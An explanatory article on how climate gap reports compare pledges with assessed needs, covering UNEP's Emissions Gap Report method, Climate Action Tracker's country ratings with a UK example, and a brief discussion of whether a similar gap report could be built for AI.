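# Gap reports that compare pledges with assessed needs, from emissions to AI

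## What a gap report is and what it needs

A gap report is a recurring publication that states the difference between what governments have pledged, or are doing, and what an independent body judges necessary. The best-known example is the Emissions Gap Report of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). In the October 2026 edition, UNEP estimated that countries' latest climate pledges, if fully delivered, would cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035. Emissions need to fall by 45% over that decade to follow the lowest path still open for bringing warming back to 1.5°C by 2100, so the pledges would deliver between a quarter and a third of the cut needed. The percentages are in UNEP's executive summary, reprinted on the blog Desdemona Despair as *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

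UNEP also publishes a companion report on the money that developing countries need to adapt to a warmer climate. Whether anyone could produce a similar report for artificial intelligence (AI) depends on what the calculation requires. Climate policy is a good place to find out, because governments there built much of what was needed themselves.

### The calculation and its requirements

A gap report rests on a subtraction:

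gap = projected outcome if governments keep their pledges − benchmark

The benchmark is the level of effort or outcome that the publisher judges necessary. For UNEP, the projected outcome is the amount of greenhouse gas the world would emit in a given year if governments kept their pledges, and the benchmark is the amount it could emit that year and still be on course to stay within a temperature limit. The emissions gap is the projected amount minus the benchmark. Since lower emissions are better, a positive number means a shortfall. UNEP now puts the gap at 16 GtCO2e for 2035, compared with total emissions of 58.4 GtCO2e in 2025. (One GtCO2e is the amount of greenhouse gases with the same warming effect as a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.) With money, where more is better, analysts subtract the supply from the need.

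A gap is the difference between what is pledged and what is needed, so it can shrink without any improvement if the benchmark for what is needed becomes less strict. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who contributed to the latest edition, warned that the 2035 gap had shrunk only because years of delay had put the stricter benchmark out of reach.

Calculating the gap between pledges and assessed needs requires quantifiable pledges, a common unit, a benchmark, and a publisher independent of the parties being assessed.

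Climate pledges only partly meet the requirement of quantity. Some countries promise a percentage cut in emissions, which converts easily into tonnes. Others set targets for energy efficiency, renewable energy or forestry without stating them in terms of emissions, and the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, puts these in a separate category in its *NDC methodology*. An analyst can still estimate how many tonnes a given amount of new solar power would save, because the promise contains a number that has a known relation to emissions. They could not do this for a promise to "promote sustainable growth", which gives no number to convert.

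The common unit matters because a tonne of methane warms the atmosphere far more than a tonne of carbon dioxide, so the two can't be meaningfully added until one is converted into the other. In the decision adopting the Paris Agreement in 2015, governments asked for accounting rules based on common metrics assessed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific assessment body. They also asked countries to use the same methods and baselines when making a pledge and when carrying it out. Both requests are in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-first session* (2016), the UN climate convention's record of the Paris conference, which also contains the treaty.

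A gap report can be more or less independent of the governments it assesses. UNEP is a body of the United Nations, whose members are the governments being assessed, but outside researchers do much of the work on its Emissions Gap Report. According to NewClimate Institute's *The Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), the report has appeared annually since 2010, and staff of the institute, a research organisation, have contributed every year since 2014. For the 2025 edition, one of them sat on the steering committee and another co-led the chapter on national pledges. A notice in UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2024* (2024) also attributes the views in it to its authors and not necessarily to UNEP.

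### Pledge and review under the Paris Agreement

UNEP adds up pledges that each government sets for itself. Under the earlier Kyoto Protocol, governments negotiated targets and timetables for cutting emissions. In *Paris*, Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016) describe the 2015 agreement as a decisive break with that approach and call its replacement "pledge and review".

The pledge is the nationally determined contribution, or NDC. Every country in the Agreement must submit one for a public registry and send a new one every five years. Each NDC should go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", though the country itself judges what that is. The legal duty is mostly procedural. Article 4 obliges governments to pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" their contributions, which is weaker than a duty to achieve them. By the time of the 2026 gap report,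 about two thirds of countries had submitted an NDC for the latest round.

Keohane and Oppenheimer thought this was necessary to get an agreement at all. Obligations stayed vague and governments kept wide discretion, which they expected many governments to use to offer less. A government can also withdraw. UNEP estimated in its *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) that the withdrawal of the United States in January 2026 would by itself cancel about 0.1°C of the recent improvement in projected warming.

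Many NDCs contain both unconditional and conditional pledges. A country could carry out an unconditional pledge with its own resources, while a conditional one depends on something else, usually money or technology from abroad. UNEP calculates the gap both with and without that support, because a projection has to assume one or the other. In the 2024 edition, the gap was around 3 GtCO2e smaller if the conditional pledges were delivered. Devpolicy's *Conditions (and risks) attached* (2019) pointed out that the governments' 2018 rulebook did not deal with conditionality, and that countries asking for support often needed to explain better what kind they wanted and what it would cost.

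Each country reports its emissions and its progress towards its NDC, and technical experts review the report. Governments deliberately kept this review gentle. Article 13 calls for a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner, respectful of national sovereignty". Every five years, governments then consider their combined progress in a global stocktake, which is supposed to inform the next round of NDCs. The OECD's *Preparing the ground for the second global stocktake of the Paris Agreement* records that the first one ended in 2023. The second was due to begin in November 2026 and is scheduled to run until November 2028, according to UNFCCC's *The second global stocktake*.

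The stocktake measures collective progress, so it does not identify individual countries whose pledges are too small. Outside analysts do some of that work, including Climate Action Tracker, which rates individual countries. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, list what the review process is meant to reveal: whether similar countries make comparable pledges, whether all the pledges together achieve the global goal, and whether countries do what they pledged. A gap report can address all three, but each requires a different comparison.

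### From a temperature goal to a benchmark

Whether the pledges are enough depends on the goal, which governments set in Article 2 of the Paris Agreement. They agreed to strengthen the response to climate change by "Holding the increase in the global average temperature to well below 2 °C" and "pursuing efforts to limit the temperature increase to 1.5 °C", both measured as warming "above pre-industrial levels".

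Agreed wording of this kind still has to be turned into a benchmark, because it gives no figure for emissions and doesn't specify how certain the world should be of staying within the limits. In the decision that accompanied the treaty, governments made a first gap calculation of their own: the pledges then available would lead to emissions of 55 gigatonnes in 2030, whereas holding warming below 2°C would require a reduction to 40. The 1.5°C goal had no official benchmark yet, so they left the emissions level to be identified in a special report that they invited the IPCC to produce in 2018.

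Scientists translate a temperature goal into emissions using pathways, which are modelled courses of emissions over time that lead to a stated amount of warming with a stated probability. A modeller might look for the cheapest way of running the world's energy system and land use that gives a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C, and then read off the emissions in 2035. In 2024, UNEP defined the emissions gap by comparison with "least-cost pathways aligned with the Paris Agreement temperature goal". The treaty does not specify the probability, so choosing one requires a judgement about acceptable risk.

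Pathways also differ in whether they allow overshoot, a period in which warming exceeds a limit before falling back below it. PBS's *Global warming will exceed 1.5 degree limit, UN says in report* describes this as a hump, with temperatures passing 1.5°C, peaking and then slowly falling. Until 2025 UNEP used a 1.5°C benchmark with "no or limited" overshoot, meaning a temporary excess of less than 0.1°C. In the 2026 summary that Desdemona Despair reprinted, UNEP concluded that this was no longer possible and adopted a pathway with a 66% chance of holding the peak to 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50% chance of being back at 1.5°C by 2100. The return would require removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air over the century, and UNEP is unsure whether that can happen. Governments had not changed the Paris goal, and UNEP regards the new pathway as still consistent with it.

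### Three kinds of gap

The emissions gap is the difference between what has been pledged and what is needed, judged by a standard set independently of the pledges. It shows whether the pledges would be enough if everyone kept them.

Down To Earth's *Unconditional NDCs project a 22 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent gap* (2023) defines an implementation gap as the difference between what countries committed to in their NDCs and the measures they have adopted. In 2024 UNEP projected that existing policies would leave global emissions in 2030 about 2 GtCO2e above the level of the unconditional pledges, and 5 GtCO2e above the level with conditional pledges included. An implementation gap is easier to defend than an emissions gap because the analyst can measure against the pledge without deciding how much warming is tolerable. It is also easier to close, since a country can do so by promising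 little and still contribute heavily to the emissions gap. UNEP found in the same edition that the members of the G20 group of large economies on course to meet their 2030 pledges were those that had strengthened their targets only moderately or not at all. Rogelj likewise noted in 2026 that countries on track tend to have targets weaker than what current trends would achieve anyway.

The third comparison is between means and need. UNEP's Adaptation Gap Report of November 2026 estimates that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035 to prepare for the effects of climate change. Developed countries provided them with between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in public finance for this purpose in 2024, according to allAfrica (2026). Governments have pledged to triple the funding by 2035, but Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026) reports that even that would cover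 at most 29% of the need. Funding and need are easy to compare in dollars, but the need is harder to establish. The Paris Agreement's adaptation goal has no number, only phrases such as "strengthening resilience", so the benchmark comes from an estimate of costs. UNEP publishes the gap regardless, so a gap report evidently does not require an agreed numerical goal, although governments may require one before they accept the report.

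### What AI has and lacks

AI meets the four requirements unevenly. Governments and AI companies have made many pledges, but most concern conduct, such as testing a system before release or sharing information about risks, and comparatively few contain a number that an analyst could add to another. Researchers can count computer chips, money or trained staff, but they have no common unit for the dangers of AI comparable to GtCO2e for greenhouse gases. Governments have not agreed on a goal, like the temperature limits, from which analysts could derive a benchmark. Research institutes and other outside groups already assess AI developers and national policies and could publish a gap report, though none has a standing in the field like UNEP's in climate policy.

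A gap report for AI could measure something narrower than "the AI gap", such as a safeguards gap. This is the difference between the protections AI developers have in place and those they promised, or those their systems' capabilities require. The comparison with promises resembles an implementation gap. A separate standard is needed to compare protections with capabilities, and some developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in an AI system at which stated safeguards become necessary. For example, a developer might decide that a model able to give real help to someone building a biological weapon requires stronger protection against theft and misuse.

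Another candidate is a capacity gap, the difference between the skills, computing power, institutions and money a country has for AI and what analysts judge it to need. This option is the closest to the Adaptation Gap Report. The countries with the largest gaps would mostly be asking for help, whereas a safeguards gap would put the most advanced developers under scrutiny.

There are three views of what an AI gap report can measure. The first is that nobody can measure a gap until governments agree on a goal, because until then the benchmark is only the publisher's preference. The second is that outsiders can already measure a safeguards gap, because developers have written down commitments and thresholds to check them against. The third is that a capacity gap is the one to measure, because statisticians already know how to count its components.

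## How UNEP calculates the emissions gap

UNEP's Emissions Gap Report is the most developed example of the calculation that an AI gap report would need. The report estimates current global emissions, then projects future emissions under existing policies and under the pledges. It selects pathways that meet a temperature limit, subtracts the emissions in those pathways from the projected emissions, and estimates how much warming each projection would cause. Choices in several of these steps can change the result by a gigatonne or more.

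### Who does the work

For the 2024 edition, UNEP worked with 58 scientists from 40 institutions in 18 countries. A chief scientific editor at the UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre coordinated them, and a steering committee oversaw the work. The committee consisted of researchers and officials from bodies such as the World Meteorological Organization and the secretariat of the UN climate convention. One committee member came from the environment ministry of Azerbaijan, which hosted that year's climate summit. UNEP's core fund paid for the work, with support from a Danish and a Dutch ministry.

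The Emissions Gap Report mostly synthesises published studies, some of them written by its own authors. NewClimate Institute, the World Resources Institute and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre all supplied both authors and estimates of how the pledges would affect emissions. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few teams do this kind of modelling, but it makes the report less independent of its sources than of governments.

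Every chapter goes through external review, although at least three of the reviewers named in 2024 had also written parts of the report. UNEP also shares the method and preliminary findings with the governments of the countries it discusses, and invites their comments.

This does not give governments a veto. In 2025, after the comment period had closed, the US government asked UNEP to remove US data from the report. Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, called that "obviously impossible", according to *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, an Inside Climate News article reprinted by e-mc2.gr.

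### Estimating current emissions

Nobody measures the world's emissions directly, so UNEP adds up separate estimates for each gas, most of them from EDGAR, a database that the Joint Research Centre maintains. For carbon dioxide from land use, which mainly means deforestation minus forest regrowth, UNEP averages three models from the Global Carbon Budget, a scientific project. It then converts everything into carbon dioxide equivalent, using the IPCC's figures for how much each gas warms the planet over a hundred years.

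UNEP broke down the total for 2023 as follows:

| Source | Emissions in 2023 (GtCO2e) | Uncertainty (GtCO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry | 39.0 | ±3.1 |
| Methane | 9.8 | ±2.9 |
| Carbon dioxide from land use | 4.0 | ±2.8 |
| Nitrous oxide | 2.6 | ±1.5 |
| Fluorinated gases | 1.7 | ±0.5 |
| Total | 57.1 | ±5.4 |

Land use contributes only 7% of total emissions, but its uncertainty is almost as large as that of all fossil fuels and industry. The uncertainty of the total is about half the sum of the separate uncertainties, because an overestimate for one gas can offset an underestimate for another.

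The Emissions Gap Report's total excludes fluorinated gases that governments already control under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer. Emissions of these gases came to about 1.5 GtCO2e in 2022. The total also excludes most wildfires, unless the fire is part of a permanent change in land use such as tropical deforestation. The fires of March 2023 to February 2024 released an estimated 8.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, but burnt land generally reabsorbs the carbon over several decades. Such exclusions distort the gap little as long as the pledges and the pathways follow the same rules.

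Global emissions in 2025 were 58.4 GtCO2e, plus or minus 5.5. That is around 0.16 GtCO2e less than in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), a news article on the latest edition. UNEP regards the data as provisional and does not conclude that emissions fell. Fossil fuel emissions rose by between 0.4% and 1.1%. The apparent fall came from land-use emissions, which are among the least certain numbers in the calculation. They dropped by about 0.5 GtCO2e, partly because there were fewer fires than in the exceptional 2024 season.

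Revisions to past estimates can be larger than the change from one year to the next. UNEP's 2025 edition put 2024 emissions at 57.7 GtCO2e, according to *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), a press release from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. The 2026 figures imply about 58.5 for the same year. Comparing the two editions' headline totals, 57.7 and then 58.4, would therefore suggest an increase of 0.7 GtCO2e, while UNEP's data show a slight decline. UNEP has also revised past estimates downward. In 2024 it adopted more detailed methane data, which lowered its estimates for the past decade by about 1 GtCO2e a year.

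Scientists and governments also count forests differently. The models behind the global total include only what people do directly to the land, such as clearing or planting trees. National inventories, the emissions accounts that governments submit to the UN, usually also include the extra growth that higher levels of carbon dioxide cause in managed forests. In 2021, land use added 4.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air according to the models, but removed a net 2.8 billion tonnes according to the inventories.

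UNEP uses the models for global totals and the inventories for individual countries, and researchers publish a conversion between the two every year. Governments tend to write their pledges in terms of their own inventories, while pathways follow the scientific convention, so adding up the pledges without converting them could make the gap look several gigatonnes smaller than it is.

### Projecting policies and pledges

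UNEP compares three main scenarios: current policies, unconditional NDCs and conditional NDCs. The conditional scenario also includes the unconditional pledges, so it is more optimistic than the unconditional scenario.

A measure counts as a current policy only if it exists as a law, executive order or equivalent by a cut-off date. Official plans and strategies do not qualify until a government gives them legal force. This keeps unfulfilled announcements out of the projection but also makes it slightly out of date. The 2024 edition relied mostly on studies published between 2022 and June 2024, and UNEP could not say whether the policies large economies adopted in the final year would make much difference.

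A projection can also change even when policies have not. The 2024 estimate of Indonesia's 2030 emissions rose by 0.3 GtCO2e, partly because analysts had found unreported coal plants that supply factories directly, and partly because of a revised land-use estimate.

The pledges take more work, because countries express them in different ways. Of the 168 NDCs in force in 2024, 148 contained a target for greenhouse gases. Analysts have to turn each type of target into tonnes:

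| Type of target | Number of NDCs | Share of global emissions | What an analyst needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut from a past year | 46 | 35% | Emissions in that year |
| Cut from a baseline scenario | 87 | 20% | What the country would have emitted without the pledge |
| Cut in emissions intensity | 5 | 32% | Future economic growth |

The simplest pledge is a cut from a past year's emissions. If a country emitted 100 million tonnes in 2010 and promises a 40% cut, the target is 60 million tonnes. A baseline target is measured against forecast emissions instead, so a country that forecasts high emissions can promise a large percentage cut and still emit more than it does today.

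Intensity targets limit emissions per unit of economic output. If a country halves its intensity in ten years, its emissions will fall by 26% if its economy grows by 4% a year, but by only 19% if it grows by 5%. Only five NDCs contained an intensity target in 2024, but they covered almost a third of global emissions. China and India both had such targets, and UNEP lowered its projection of emissions under the unconditional pledges that year mainly because of them.

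Many pledges leave out part of a country's emissions. In 2024, 89 NDCs had a target that covered every sector of the economy, and only 23 covered all the gases listed in the Kyoto Protocol. Analysts have to estimate the uncovered emissions separately. The UN climate convention's secretariat, which publishes its own synthesis of the pledges, estimates these emissions for all countries as a group (UNFCCC, *NDC synthesis report technical annex*).

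Thirty-five NDCs were entirely conditional in 2024, so those countries had no pledge to include in the unconditional scenario. For such countries, UNFCCC (2022) used "business as usual", meaning what the country would emit without the pledge. UNEP instead counted South Africa's only pledge, which was conditional, in the unconditional total for the G20. Either choice is defensible, but the first gives higher emissions wherever the pledge requires a cut below business as usual.

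Some countries have no pledge for the year being assessed. When UNEP produced the 2025 edition, only 60 parties to the Paris Agreement, covering 63% of global emissions, had submitted or announced new targets for 2035, according to PBL. Modellers commonly assume that a country without a new target will follow its current policies. In 2024, before governments had submitted targets for 2035, UNEP extended the 2030 pledges by assuming that countries would keep up the same level of effort.

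UNEP uses estimates from several teams to convert national pledges into a global total, and these estimates differ. For the 2024 edition, three modelling groups and two open-source tools estimated how much the pledges had improved since the Paris Agreement. The central estimate was that countries' current unconditional pledges would reduce 2030 emissions by 5 GtCO2e more than their original ones, with a range of 2.2 to 8 GtCO2e.

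UNEP's estimates are less certain for later years. Its range for emissions under current policies was 53–59 GtCO2e in 2030 and 44–62 in 2035, three times as wide. The central estimates for 2035 were 57 GtCO2e under current policies, 54 under unconditional pledges and 51 under conditional ones. These differences between scenarios are much smaller than the uncertainty within each one. They are still informative, because errors in projected population or economic growth would tend to shift all three estimates in the same direction.

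### Choosing the pathways

The least-cost pathways come from integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system, land use and the climate in one set of equations. A model that discounts future costs heavily gives little weight to costs in the distant future, so it postpones more of the emissions cuts and makes the 2035 benchmark easier to meet.

UNEP has used different probabilities for the two temperature limits. In 2024, its 2°C pathways had about a 66% chance of staying below 2°C throughout the century. Its 1.5°C pathways had at least a 50% chance of being below 1.5°C in 2100 and at least a 33% chance of staying below it until then. If UNEP had required 66% for both limits, the emissions benchmark for 1.5°C would have been lower and the gap larger.

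Another choice is the year strong action begins, since a least-cost model assumes that the whole world starts cutting emissions at once. The pathways in the 2024 edition started in 2020, although emissions had risen since then. UNEP calculated that even if countries closed the gap by 2030, the delay would have added 20–35 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, enough to cause 0.01–0.02°C of extra warming. That increase is small, but a pathway that starts in the past becomes harder to follow every year.

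The pathways that UNEP adopted in 2026 start in 2025 and stay within limits that the modellers considered feasible and sustainable. The new 2°C pathway has a 66% chance of keeping peak warming to 1.9°C or less, only slightly above the 1.7–1.8°C peak in the lowest pathway back to 1.5°C. The two pathways differ much more in how fast emissions must fall.

### The 2026 gap, step by step

The summary reprinted by Desdemona Despair lists the cuts from 2025 levels that each pathway requires, with the range across the modelled pathways in brackets. Applying each cut to 58.4 GtCO2e gives a rough figure for the remaining emissions.

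| | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut for the lowest-overshoot 1.5°C pathway | 18% (15–36) | 45% (30–60) | 69% (60–76) |
| Emissions remaining, GtCO2e | 47.9 | 32.1 | 18.1 |
| Cut for the 2°C pathway | 11% (0–23) | 24% (9–51) | 37% (26–73) |
| Emissions remaining, GtCO2e | 52.0 | 44.4 | 36.8 |
| Cut if countries deliver their pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% | – |
| Emissions remaining, GtCO2e | 53.7–55.5 | 49.6–52.0 | – |

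The 1.5°C pathway requires emissions to fall by an average of 5.7% a year between 2025 and 2035. Carbon dioxide emissions would need to reach net zero by about 2050, with people removing as much from the air as they emit. Temperatures would peak at around the same time.

UNEP estimates that if countries deliver both their unconditional and conditional pledges, the 2035 gap will be 16 GtCO2e for the 1.5°C pathway and 6 GtCO2e for the 2°C pathway. The 1.5°C gap would have been 25 GtCO2e under the previous edition's stricter benchmark.

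Gaps calculated from the percentages in the table differ slightly from these results. If the 15% cut is the one that includes conditional pledges, the pledges would reduce 2035 emissions to 49.6 GtCO2e. The 1.5°C pathway allows 32.1 GtCO2e, so the gap would be 17.5 GtCO2e rather than 16. The same calculation for the 2°C pathway gives 5.3 GtCO2e rather than 6.

Rounding can explain only the smaller of these differences. UNEP rounds its percentages to whole numbers, so each could be off by up to half a point, or 0.3 GtCO2e. Two such errors could raise 5.3 to 5.8, which rounds to 6, but could lower 17.5 only to 16.9, which rounds to 17.

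A different estimate of the pledges would not explain the rest of the difference either, because it would move both gaps in the same direction, and one needs to go down while the other goes up or stays the same. The rest must therefore come from the pathways, most likely because each pathway figure is the median of many model runs. The median percentage cut and the median number of tonnes can come from different runs, and the models do not all start from exactly 58.4 GtCO2e in 2025. So a 45% cut in the models is not quite the same as 45% off UNEP's estimate of current emissions.

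The discrepancy of 1.5 GtCO2e is small compared with the spread of the pathways. The cut required by 2035 for the 1.5°C pathway ranges from 30% to 60%. With the pledges held at 49.6 GtCO2e, the gap would be between about 9 and 26 GtCO2e. For the 2°C pathway, the required cut ranges from 9% to 51%, which would put the gap between zero and 21 GtCO2e. The low end is zero because the least demanding runs allow more emissions than the pledges would produce.

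UNEP's published ranges for the gap have not always included this spread. The 2024 edition put the 2035 gap between conditional pledges and the 1.5°C pathway at 26 GtCO2e, with a range of 19–33. Subtracting the median pathway of 25 GtCO2e from the lowest and highest projections for the pledges, 43 and 57, gives 18–32, which is close to the published range. That range therefore seems to reflect uncertainty about the pledges but to leave out the pathways' own range of 20–27, which shows how much the models differed on the emissions level needed.

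### From emissions to warming

Carbon dioxide accumulates, so how warm the world gets depends mainly on the total that people emit over time, rather than on the gap in 2035 alone. In the 2026 summary, UNEP estimated that every five years of emissions at current levels adds around 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air and about 0.1°C to peak warming.

To estimate warming by 2100, the Emissions Gap Report has to extend each scenario far beyond the last date in any NDC. It assumes that countries continue the level of effort that their policies or pledges imply. Because scientists do not know exactly how strongly the climate responds to emissions, each scenario produces a range of temperatures with different probabilities.

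UNEP's headline figures give the level that warming has a 66% chance of staying below. In 2024 it projected 3.1°C under current policies. For the same emissions, the figure was 2.9°C at a 50% chance and 3.6°C at 90%. Comparing projections from different organisations requires checking which probability each one uses, because that choice alone can change the result by more than the difference between current policies and the pledges.

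In the 2026 edition, UNEP projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries deliver their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Climate Action Tracker makes its own projections, and its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives similar figures of 2.7°C and 2.6°C.

The figure for current policies is the same as in the 2025 edition, but the figure for pledges is higher than that edition's range of 2.3–2.5°C. The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement may account for some of the increase.

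Among government pledges, those to reach net zero emissions around the middle of the century make the largest difference to projected warming. UNEP models them in a separate scenario. In 2024, including them lowered projected warming from 2.6°C to 1.9°C, so whether the world seems close to meeting the 2°C limit depends on whether the reader trusts these pledges. By June of that year, 101 parties to the Paris Agreement had made a net-zero pledge, but only 28 had put it into law, and 17 relied on an announcement by a senior official. UNEP found limited progress on the signs that countries would carry out their pledges, such as detailed plans and near-term cuts consistent with the goal.

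### How a change of method moved the 2025 headline

Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, projected warming fell by 0.3°C, from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C under pledges and from 3.1°C to 2.8°C under current policies.

UNEP attributed 0.1°C of the 0.3°C headline improvement to changes in its own method. According to the abstract of UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), the American withdrawal would cancel another 0.1°C, so the new NDCs had "barely moved the needle". That left only about 0.1°C from policies and pledges that UNEP expected to last.

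Improving a method lets a publisher correct known errors, but it can also mislead readers who compare this year's number with last year's and assume that the difference shows what governments have done. UNEP dealt with this by stating how much of the change came from the new method. It could go further by recalculating earlier editions each time the method changes, so that the figures would be comparable.

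## How the Climate Action Tracker rates individual countries

UNEP's emissions gap covers the whole world, whereas Climate Action Tracker rates individual governments. Two research organisations, Climate Analytics and NewClimate Institute, have run the project since 2009, according to NewClimate Institute's *COP30 press conference*. They analyse 40 governments, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Little change in warming outlook for four years*, and the countries they cover produce roughly four fifths of global emissions.

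Rating a country requires dividing the world's remaining emissions among countries, which measuring the global gap does not. Governments agreed on temperature limits in Paris, but they never agreed on this division. The treaty refers only to "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". The tracker's researchers therefore have to construct national benchmarks themselves, and they construct two for each country.

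### Two national benchmarks

One benchmark is the country's fair share, the effort it owes under a chosen principle of equity. Researchers disagree about which principle to use. Some think the countries that emitted most in the past should cut most, others that the richest should, and others that emissions per person should become equal everywhere. According to Climate Action Tracker's *Fair share*, the tracker collects more than 40 published studies, adds its own calculations, and sorts the results by principle into seven categories. It gives each category the same weight, so that principles with more studies don't count for more. It then removes the most extreme 5% at each end. The remaining results form the country's fair-share range, from the most to the least demanding emissions level that the literature supports.

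To get from a range to a benchmark, the tracker picks a point at the same relative position in every country's range, chosen so that the national emissions add up to a global pathway. Ritz (2022), in *Towards a Methodology for Specifying States' Mitigation Obligations*, a peer-reviewed legal study, worked out the formula from the tracker's 2019 data:

threshold = top of range − s × (top of range − bottom of range)

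The fraction s is the same for every country. For 2020 it was one third for the 2°C threshold and 57% for the 1.5°C threshold. A country with a range of 100 to 400 million tonnes would have had to stay below 300 million for 2°C and below 229 million for 1.5°C. The tracker has since changed how it draws the ranges, but it still uses the same relative position in every range.

The other benchmark, the modelled domestic pathway, is based on where emissions cuts are cheapest, regardless of who should pay for them. Climate Action Tracker's *Modelled domestic pathways* describes how analysts calculate it. They start with global least-cost pathways like those UNEP uses and drop any that need more carbon removal than the IPCC considers sustainable. These pathways give emissions for only five world regions, so the analysts divide each region's emissions among its countries. For energy, industry and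 waste, they assume every country's emissions per unit of economic output will converge on the regional level by 2100. For agriculture, they keep each country's share of the region's emissions at its 2015 level. They use the median result for each level of warming as the threshold.

The tracker warns that the models underestimate how early developed countries could reach net zero, partly because the models keep fossil fuels in use for longer than necessary. For those countries, the pathway is closer to a minimum than a target. The pathway also gives a country with a carbon-heavy economy a larger allowance at first than a cleaner country of the same size, because convergence starts from present conditions.

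For rich countries, the fair share is usually stricter than the domestic pathway, and for some it would mean cutting emissions to around zero within a decade. For many poorer countries, the domestic pathway is stricter. Under the tracker's approach, a rich country should follow its domestic pathway at home and pay for cuts abroad to make up the rest of its fair share, while a poorer one should receive financial help to cut more than its fair share requires.

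For example, Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC* (2026) puts India's 1.5°C threshold for 2035 emissions at 3.5 GtCO2e based on its fair share and 2.2 GtCO2e based on the domestic pathway. India would be responsible for reducing its emissions to 3.5 GtCO2e with its own resources, and would need foreign support to help cut the remaining 1.3 GtCO2e.

### From benchmarks to ratings

The tracker uses five categories. Apart from the best, each corresponds to a range of warming by the end of the century:

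| Rating | Warming if all countries followed the same approach |
|---|---|
| 1.5°C Paris Agreement compatible | Within the 1.5°C limit |
| Almost sufficient | Below 2°C, but not well below |
| Insufficient | 2–3°C |
| Highly insufficient | 3–4°C |
| Critically insufficient | Above 4°C |

For the fair share rating, "if all countries followed the same approach" means that every country chooses the same relative position within its own range. For the domestic pathways rating, it means that every country's emissions match a least-cost pathway for that level of warming. Neither means that all countries cut emissions by the same percentage. The temperature therefore describes how demanding a target is, rather than predicting the warming that the country's own emissions will cause.

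Four elements can receive a rating, and Climate Action Tracker's *CAT rating methodology* (2021) sets out the rules for each:

- **Policies and action.** Analysts project emissions under current policies and compare them with whichever benchmark is more favourable to the country. In practice, this is usually the domestic pathway for developed countries and fair share for developing ones.
- **Domestic or internationally supported target.** The domestic pathway is the benchmark for what a country plans to achieve within its borders. If the country needs outside help, the tracker rates its conditional pledge.
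- **Fair-share target.** The fair share is the benchmark for what a country promises to do with its own resources, at home or abroad.
- **Climate finance.** For countries that should be supporting others, the tracker considers how much they give, whether the amount is growing, what they have promised, and whether they still finance fossil fuels overseas. It does not convert the money into tonnes, because the effect of a given sum on emissions is too uncertain.

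The tracker calculates the overall rating by averaging the two target ratings, then averaging the result with the policies rating. Good climate finance can raise the fair-share part. If the average falls between two categories, the country gets the poorer one. The overall rating does not correspond to a level of warming because it mixes different kinds of comparison. The tracker assesses net-zero targets separately and does not count them towards the overall rating. It also leaves out forests because the carbon they absorb varies widely from year to year and can return to the air.

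In August 2026, the tracker kept the European Union at "Insufficient", lowered Brazil to "Highly insufficient" and left Türkiye, the host of that year's climate summit, at "Critically insufficient", according to Climate Action Tracker's *EU slipping on action amid climate breakdown, aided by Germany*.

Broad categories can hide how close a country is to a boundary. The EU's 2030 target is only just "Almost sufficient" on the domestic pathway. Climate Action Tracker's *EU* gives it that rating in one place and "Insufficient" in another.

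### The United Kingdom's rating

The UK's 2030 target has a different rating under each of the two benchmarks. The target is to cut emissions to at least 68% below their 1990 level, which would leave 254 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (MtCO2e). The ratings below come from Climate Action Tracker's *United Kingdom*, which predates the government's latest delivery plan.

| Element | Benchmark | Rating |
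|---|---|---|
| Policies and action | Domestic pathway | Insufficient |
| 2030 target | Domestic pathway | Almost sufficient |
| 2030 target | Fair share | Insufficient |
| Climate finance | Fair share of international funding | Highly insufficient |
| Overall | – | Insufficient |

Under current policies, the UK would emit between 316 and 351 MtCO2e in 2030. Climate Action Tracker bases its rating on the middle of that range, about 334 MtCO2e, which is 80 MtCO2e above the target. It would have rated the policies "Almost sufficient" at the lower end of the range. Credible policies cover only 38% of the cuts the UK needs to reach its target, or 61% if policies with funding or delivery risks are included.

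The UK's target is about two percentage points, or roughly 16 MtCO2e, short of the 1.5°C domestic pathway. It just about met the benchmark under older scenarios. The world then made too little progress, so the remaining cuts had to be faster, and the tracker downgraded the target even though the UK had not weakened it.

To improve its fair-share rating, the UK would have to cut at least another 296 MtCO2e. That would bring its emissions below zero, to about −42 MtCO2e, which it could hardly achieve by 2030 within its own borders. The Climate Action Tracker expects climate finance to cover much of the difference, but it rates the UK's climate finance as "Highly insufficient". The government plans to cut development aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income and is meeting part of its climate finance pledge by reclassifying existing aid.

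The overall rating is easy to reproduce by scoring each category from one (worst) to five (best). The target scores four on the domestic pathway and three on fair share, an average of 3.5. The finance rating is too low to raise that average. Policies score three, and averaging that with the target's 3.5 gives 3.25, which the tracker rounds down to "Insufficient". Rating the policies at the optimistic end of their range would raise the overall average to 3.75, which still rounds down to "Insufficient".

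The UK therefore has an implementation gap of about 80 MtCO2e, a gap of about 16 between its target and the domestic pathway, and a gap of at least 296 between its target and its fair share. A journalist could truthfully report any of the three as the country's shortfall.

### Adding the countries up

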